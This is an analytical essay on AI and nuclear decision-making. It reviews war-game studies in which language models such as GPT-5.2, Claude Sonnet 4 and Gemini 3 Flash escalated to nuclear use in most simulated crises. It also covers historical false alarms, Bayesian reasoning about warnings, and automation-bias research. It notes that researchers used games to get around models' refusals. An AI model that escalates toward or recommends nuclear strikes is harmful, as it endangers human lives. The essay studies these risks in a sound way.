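*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies, both from 2024, of models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues gave models control of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses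 changed with the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a scale from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides acted at the same time. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that would push them one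 to three steps higher on the scale of actions.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows the percentage of the games each model played in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
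|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, an accident raised an already extreme action to the top level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of actions.

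King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats, but in the paper some form of nuclear signalling occurred in every game. Payne's scale also ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still count as crossing the threshold for nuclear use. Claude once chose such a threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual nuclear strikes could be slightly below 95%.

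GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. That is worrying because AI might advise a president who has seven minutes to decide. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent enemy first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

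### How far the rules drove the results

The game rewarded escalation. A player that chose a milder action than its opponent lost ground, and a player that surrendered lost the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a player whose threat was unconvincing had a reason to use one. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but no real citizens' lives depended on the models' choices.

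The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, models read that failure to strike first "means certain destruction". Another included a reminder of the taboo against nuclear weapons, followed by an instruction to consider every option. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so it is unsurprising that Gemini, playing that leader, wrote about the advantages of seeming unpredictable.

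Payne reasonably replies that the three models behaved very differently even though they received the same rules and characters and each played both sides. In one 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The setup therefore didn't dictate every move, but all three models may still have used nuclear weapons far more often than they would have under rules that rewarded restraint, which the study didn't test.

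The benchmark from Jensen and colleagues, a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, comes closer to one. It has 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and no territory to win. Eight models answered every question five times, recommending a course of action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

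Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed Payne's nuclear threshold in most of its games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to the Claude model in Payne's games, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but these results are strong evidence against treating the 95% figure as a fixed property of language models.

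However, the models' advice in the benchmark was inconsistent to a degree that would be unacceptable in a human adviser. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, despite having no new information.

Models also answered differently depending on the country they were advising, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since certain countries openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models.

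Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which launching nuclear weapons was always the winning move. Some recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Researchers who use games to get around refusals may therefore be measuring behaviour that an official asking a direct question would never see.

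### What a game can tell a leader

Panda and Reddie object to calling these experiments war games. A war game is a way to learn how people make decisions in a difficult situation, and the discussion afterwards is often as valuable as the moves. A game between two models provides information about those models, but not about what a president would do or how a president would use a model's advice.

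Panda and Reddie are unsurprised that AI models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about accepting a defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and keep most of their doubts private, because deterrence depends on enemies believing their threats. A model trained on public text may therefore learn the threats without the hesitation. Panda and Reddie present this as a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by training otherwise identical models on different nuclear texts.

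Their main objection is right, but the experiments are still useful to someone deciding whether to buy a decision-support tool, because a buyer needs to know how the model behaves, whatever that reveals about humans. A model whose answer changes when someone repeats the question or switches language has a serious defect for nuclear planning. The experiments can reveal such defects, but they can't show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war with AI involved.

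The most useful missing experiment would give the same crisis to experienced officials, some with AI advice and some without. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their results, and they recommend studying how people and models work together. Until someone runs such a study, the effect of a restrained or aggressive model on the final decision will remain unknown. All of these studies also used general-purpose models, often older ones, and a military product with its own instructions and documents could behave differently.

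### The case for using AI

Supporters of AI in this field generally don't want it to choose when to launch. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help leaders understand "escalation pathways", the sequences of moves that could make a crisis worse. Peters also insists that responsible countries cannot leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer.

There is a good argument for some of these uses, because in the present system tired operators already have to judge incomplete data under severe pressure. A program that quickly identified a broken sensor could prevent a disaster, and a better summary could help a president realise that the evidence for an attack was weak. Refusing to use AI therefore has risks too, which critics overlook when they count only the errors it would add.

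The benefit is clearest when the software gives people a reason to wait. If its output leads a president to mistake an attack for a false alarm, the United States could lose its silo missiles, which would be a catastrophe, but it would still have its submarines. The opposite mistake would be worse because the president could start a nuclear war. It is therefore safer to use software to look for evidence that an alarm is false than for evidence that it is real, although an enemy who knew about this preference would try to exploit it.

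Much of the value may also come long before any missile is launched. Panda and Reddie have doubts about using models as players in war games, but expect them to be very useful for preparing the games. A model can write detailed scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons didn't match their actions. People have time to check all of this. Using models could also make exercises cheaper and more frequent, which would give senior advisers more of the practice that Chambers and colleagues worried they lacked.

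## False alarms and how far a warning should be believed

Warning systems have several times reported a nuclear attack that wasn't happening. These false alarms are the best evidence of how officers behave when their screens show incoming missiles. They are also the main support for a common argument about AI, that people must remain part of launch decisions because people caught the machines' mistakes.

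### Alarm counts

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gave a rare official count of American alarms.

The military had three levels of emergency call. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

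| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Routine calls averaged almost seven a day, and a possible threat came up about twice a week. The routine calls came from sensors that had detected something real, such as heat resembling a missile's exhaust, or from changes to the sensors themselves. Separately, NORAD thought computer and communications faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

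Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects, while computer errors caused the other two. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, got the call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

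### Training data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memo filed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning computer, which automatically passed it to other command centres. More than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400.

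However, satellites and radars also sent some of their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, and those data showed no launches. Officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. By Brown's account, the conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the first appearance of the test data. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, though the president was not aboard.

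Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects that version, because the data came from test software and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of tests, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

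### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the summer of 1980 a failing chip, worth less than 50 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles,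 then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different data. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers the other command posts were asking about. The Pentagon duty officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command's flying command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous" and sees no good reason for the conference.

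Three days later, engineers ran the same equipment again to find the fault. They reproduced it, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines a second time. Within four minutes, NORAD said there was no attack, but the crews stayed on alert for another 13. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference. That seems to be a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on the day of the alarm, says the alarm stayed below that level.

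Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted the best-known story from these years. According to Gates, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because of the hour and because the faulty chip produced numbers made of 2s and 0s.

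The chip may not fully explain the false alarms. Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make the chip fail again in tests. Podvig points out that random 2s don't explain screens that showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and six on 6 June.

Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since starting a bomber's engines can be premature but is still far from an attack.

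### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American ICBM, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's heat sensor. This is a best guess based on the positions of the sun, the satellite and the base.

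Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had also gone into service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and Petrov knew its software well from working on it. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the alert seemed suspiciously strong and clear because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Radar operators had registered no missiles. If they were using ground radars, this was weak evidence at first, because those radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact.

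Petrov remembered calling headquarters to report a malfunction and then waiting 23 minutes to be sure. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov "took no action" and that the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically.

Podvig doubts the common claim that Petrov saved the world, because the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own territory, and several higher command levels would have assessed the alarm first. A wrong report from Petrov would probably not have started a war by itself. But Petrov couldn't count on this, and no one knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a confirmed warning in such a tense year.

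### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected a large, fast-climbing rocket that resembled an American submarine missile. One explanation was that it carried a single warhead to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that it had led to the first use of the presidential nuclear briefcase.

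Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was flying away from their territory. Accounts differ on whether Yeltsin considered a nuclear launch or officers simply followed the procedure for an unidentified missile. Most of the evidence is statements Russian officials made afterwards, so the incident is harder to judge than the American ones.

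Unlike the other three alarms, this one came from a sensor that had detected a real rocket. A better sensor would have confirmed the launch but would not have shown that the rocket carried scientific instruments.

### How much one alarm proves

A warning is only as believable as the attack was likely before it came. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

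*odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. This starting figure is called the prior. A sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks, but also in 0.1% of cases when there is no attack. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 99 ÷ 0.1 = 990:

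*(1 ÷ 99,999) × 990 ≈ 0.0099, or a probability of about 1%*

If the same situation occurred 100,000 times, the sensor would detect the one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. Even with such a good sensor, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

| Prior | Evidence | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Alarms from two fully independent sensors | 91% |
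| 1 in 100,000 | A second alarm that only doubles the odds | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm, while an independent second sensor detects nothing | 9% |

In a crisis that raises the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 100, a single alarm is as convincing as two independent alarms in calm times. Leaders' expectations therefore matter as much as the quality of the sensors. If a frightened leader assumes a 1 in 100 chance of attack when the true chance is 1 in 100,000, an alarm will seem 91% likely to be real instead of 1%, even though the sensor is working as designed.

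Calm relations between Washington and Moscow probably helped during the 1979 false alarm. They allowed officers to be sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, warns that the same false alarms could have ended worse during a confrontation, when more nervous officials might have sent bombers into the air.

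A crisis can also make false alarms more common. If the prior chance of an attack were 1 in 100 and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, one alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 91%. Officers could allow for this only if they knew the rate had changed, and during a crisis they might not.

AI that filters out false tracks could improve these figures, but a second source would still be necessary. In calm times, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the chance that a single alarm meant a real attack from 1% to only 9%.

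Petrov used a different kind of evidence, the size of the reported attack. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles and, generously, that all false alarms would look this small. The alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.9 instead of 990. With a prior of 1 in 100, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to 9%. This reasoning depends on the assumption that the enemy would rarely begin with so few missiles, so it would be much less safe today against a country that has only a few dozen missiles or might choose a limited strike.

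### When a second sensor counts

The rise from 1% to 91% requires the two sensors to have no faults in common, which is hard to achieve. The same line of sunlight could have produced all five reported launches in 1983, so they were not necessarily five separate pieces of evidence. The 28 or 29 levels of checks had a similar weakness, since further checks on a misleading signal add little if the same error can pass all of them.

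The Soviet Union appears to have responded by adding a satellite in a different orbit. Forden and colleagues explain that it could view the American missile fields from another angle, so a reflection that caused a false alarm on one satellite would not cause one on the other. But the new satellite also detected heat, so it would share any fault that didn't depend on the viewing angle. A radar is more independent because it doesn't detect heat.

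A satellite and a radar are not independent sources of warning if their data pass through the same faulty computer. In 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked correctly, but errors arose in the computer systems that handled warning data. Officers recognised the errors because they could compare the computer's output with data directly from the sensors. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make this comparison, under most conditions, before alerting bomber crews. Software that merges all the sensor data into one display could make the comparison harder unless officers can still see the original data.

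The order in which sensors report also matters. In June 1978 a computer error made a radar in the American warning network report an attack. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack seemed very unlikely from the beginning, because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and the earlier sensors should already have raised the alarm. A sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence against one only if the sensor has had time to detect it, and officers should expect empty radar screens in the first minutes of an ICBM attack.

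### What the record proves about human judgement

After the American false alarms, Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the Pentagon was confident its human safeguards would catch every false alarm, whatever its cause. People who want to keep AI out of launch decisions often argue similarly that humans must stay involved because humans stopped these errors.

One problem with the record of false alarms is that it contains only cases that ended well. If officers had mistaken a false alarm for a real attack and started a nuclear war, there might have been no Senate investigation to count it. Anyone able to study the record would find no false alarm that caused such a war, whether officers had shown excellent judgement or had merely been lucky.

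Even without this problem, the sample is tiny. If officers had a 53% chance of badly mishandling each serious alarm, they would still handle four in a row without such a mistake about 5% of the time, so four successes can't rule out a failure rate that high. The 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's count look more reassuring, but most were probably easy to dismiss. Secrecy distorts the record further. The public did not learn about the alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades, and far fewer Soviet and Russian documents are available.

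The record includes smaller mistakes because people survived to report them. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce a known fault, officers started bomber engines and called a senior conference about data they already believed were false. But they never ordered the bombers to take off. This is decent evidence that several layers of people can stop a false alarm from spreading in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in a crisis, when an alarm is harder to dismiss.

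The argument also overlooks human error. Someone may have put the test data into NORAD's system in 1979, and someone failed to pass on Norway's message in 1995. After the 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, both in March 1980, in which test data entered the warning system as real data. In one, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Both times, staff knew that tests were under way and quickly rejected the data.

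These errors weaken any claim that people are more reliable than machines, but they are a poor reason to remove the officers who judge warnings. Most of the errors came from people who tested or maintained the equipment or passed on messages, and an automated warning system would still need people to do those jobs. Removing the duty officers would take away a chance to catch mistakes and leave most of the causes in place.

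A machine could also have caught some of these false alarms. In June 1980, a simple program that compared the reported number of missiles with the sensor data could have rejected the warning almost instantly. NORAD did install a software check after the 3 June alarm, but it failed to stop the next one. Petrov's case is stronger evidence for the value of human judgment, because the computer had already approved the warning and Petrov assessed it using his idea of how an American attack would begin, which the computer's checks did not include.

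Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". In 1980, officers gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers, although their sensors showed no attack. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment from a sophisticated AI instead. Calling NORAD might not resolve the question if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its answer. The false alarms are therefore a reason to keep people who have separate evidence, enough time to examine it and permission to reject the computer's answer, but a much weaker reason to keep someone who can only approve what is on the screen.

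## Automation bias under time pressure

An officer who has the power to reject a computer's warning may still fail to use that power. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when an officer in a warning centre believes a false alarm on the screen. They make an omission error when they miss something because the aid didn't report it, such as a real missile that the software had filtered out.

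Trusting a machine is often sensible. If an aid is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, the officer should usually follow the aid and will then be wrong in 5% of cases. Those mistakes count as automation bias only if the officer had other evidence that pointed to the right answer and didn't use it. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misdescribe their cause and lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

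Complacency is a more general loss of attention that can happen without a machine. Researchers can distinguish it from automation bias by giving the same task to people with and without an aid. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. A warning officer could make either mistake, and measures that reduce one may not reduce the other.

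### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always correct but the aid could be wrong. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

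| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | – | 3.9 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of them. (Skitka's discussion implies 35%, but the averages in the table add up only with 41%.) Complacency alone can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same task and the same gauges. Students with the aid made commission errors even more often, following 65% of its wrong instructions although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

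The aid still improved the students' overall score, and it would be worth having if every mistake did equal harm. But a nuclear warning system could handle thousands of events correctly and still do more harm than good by raising one convincing false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, where some errors also do far more harm than others.

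On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes therefore isn't enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in a simulator and found that some later remembered instrument readings that had never appeared, but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. This complicates accident investigations, because an honest operator may wrongly recall having checked.

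### Why people follow wrong advice

People might check the other evidence but give it too little weight, or they might not check it at all. Skitka tried to determine which by using written scenarios that showed readers both the computer's advice and the other evidence. In one, 70 students had to shut down an aircraft engine that was on fire. The computer indicated engine 1, the gauges indicated engine 2, and the students were told how reliable each source was.

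In the scenarios, students usually followed whichever was more reliable, the gauges or the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that participants in the flight task made commission errors because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and disbelieved them. That seems plausible, but the students in the scenarios had no time limit and no other tasks.

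In two further scenarios, participants showed a different bias, towards acting. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where either the computer or the gauges called for an emergency shutdown and the other source reported no problem. The students favoured whichever source called for the shutdown, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. This preference was stronger when ignoring a real fault could release radiation. In a similar scenario about a car with a possible engine fault, participants also preferred to act, but the preference disappeared when stopping the car was dangerous.

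This matters for nuclear decisions because a warning of attack puts pressure on the president to act, since silo missiles may not survive a delay. But launching missiles, unlike shutting down a reactor, is not the cautious choice. The car scenario suggests that people become less eager to act when acting is dangerous, so a president might well hesitate. The president's choice could depend heavily on whether advisers describe waiting as a decision to keep the submarines in reserve or as a failure to respond.

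### Tests with military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds in which they learned whether each answer was right, they completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested and whether the advice was correct.

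People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people confident in AI without making them much aware of its faults. This explanation is reasonable, but these rates measure willingness to follow AI rather than automation bias itself, because changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong. Very few people were at the expert end, with only 25 participants answering both questions about AI correctly.

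Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets wrongly switched their answers in an estimated 8.3% of cases where the AI gave bad advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

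This result is encouraging and is some of the only experimental evidence on automation bias in a military group. Military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but the experiment can't establish that, because the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also not experienced officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

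Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these trials, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. This figure looks too high, because the AI was right in only about half the trials, and people would have had to reject roughly 90% of its correct advice. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The rates for wrong advice may similarly be too low, because someone who had already made the AI's mistake couldn't switch to it.

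### What a deadline changes

Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. In the nine-country experiment, participants were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and aircraft that were harder to recognise. Either could have made people rely more on advice.

The most direct recent test comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined pathologists who used AI with and without time pressure. It measured how far the AI's suggestion moved each doctor's estimate, using a quantity called weight of advice. The standard formula is:

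*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

If a doctor first estimates 40, sees the AI suggest 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the AI, and 1 means the doctor adopted its answer completely.

The average weight was significantly higher under time pressure. Automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time, and the researchers concluded that a deadline made it more severe. But the AI also seemed to offset some of the harm that deadlines did to the doctors' unaided work. A deadline can therefore make an aid more useful while making people less critical of it, which complicates the decision to install one.

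The researchers also found that pathologists often rejected suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Time pressure can lead people to defer to a machine, but it also leaves them less time to correct a bad first judgement.

An aid's reliability may also worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, probably because people who rarely catch a machine's mistakes stop looking for them. Better warning software would make fewer errors, but officers might catch a smaller share of them.

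### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn blame a chain of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the units usually left the system on its automated settings.

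These accidents resemble commission errors, but the operators' psychology was only part of the cause. If an organisation teaches its crews to trust a system's classifications, a crew member who does so is following the rules. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about military procedures generally, arguing that an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause a disaster even if no individual is biased.

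The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system supplied tracking data that showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had recognised the plane as an airliner and that crew members under extreme stress trusted their own mistaken judgement instead, but this makes the system's output sound clearer than it was.

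Keeping people in control did not prevent either disaster. A general instruction to be sceptical of computers would have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, who needed to doubt their system more, but not the Vincennes crew, who should have believed their ship's data. To tell which situation they are in, officers need evidence the computer didn't produce, such as a radio call or a reading from a separate sensor.

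### The Minab school strike

The evidence on AI's role in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is much less settled. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record did not reflect the changes. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that sources blamed people working with outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare these images with older ones had little reason to question the target.

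Later reports give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named several causes. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer.

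The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and US Central Command, which ran the war, then held on to it.

The retired general David Petraeus believes a person approved the strike, but automation bias could still have contributed if Maven's recommendation led analysts to skip checks they would otherwise have made. There are other possible explanations for the missing checks. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. An analyst with the same outdated record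 and no AI could have chosen the same target.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares a target list with public maps could flag a school for a person to review, a possibility that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes. But if analysts start to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military, the software will become a new source of automation bias.

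### Which remedies work

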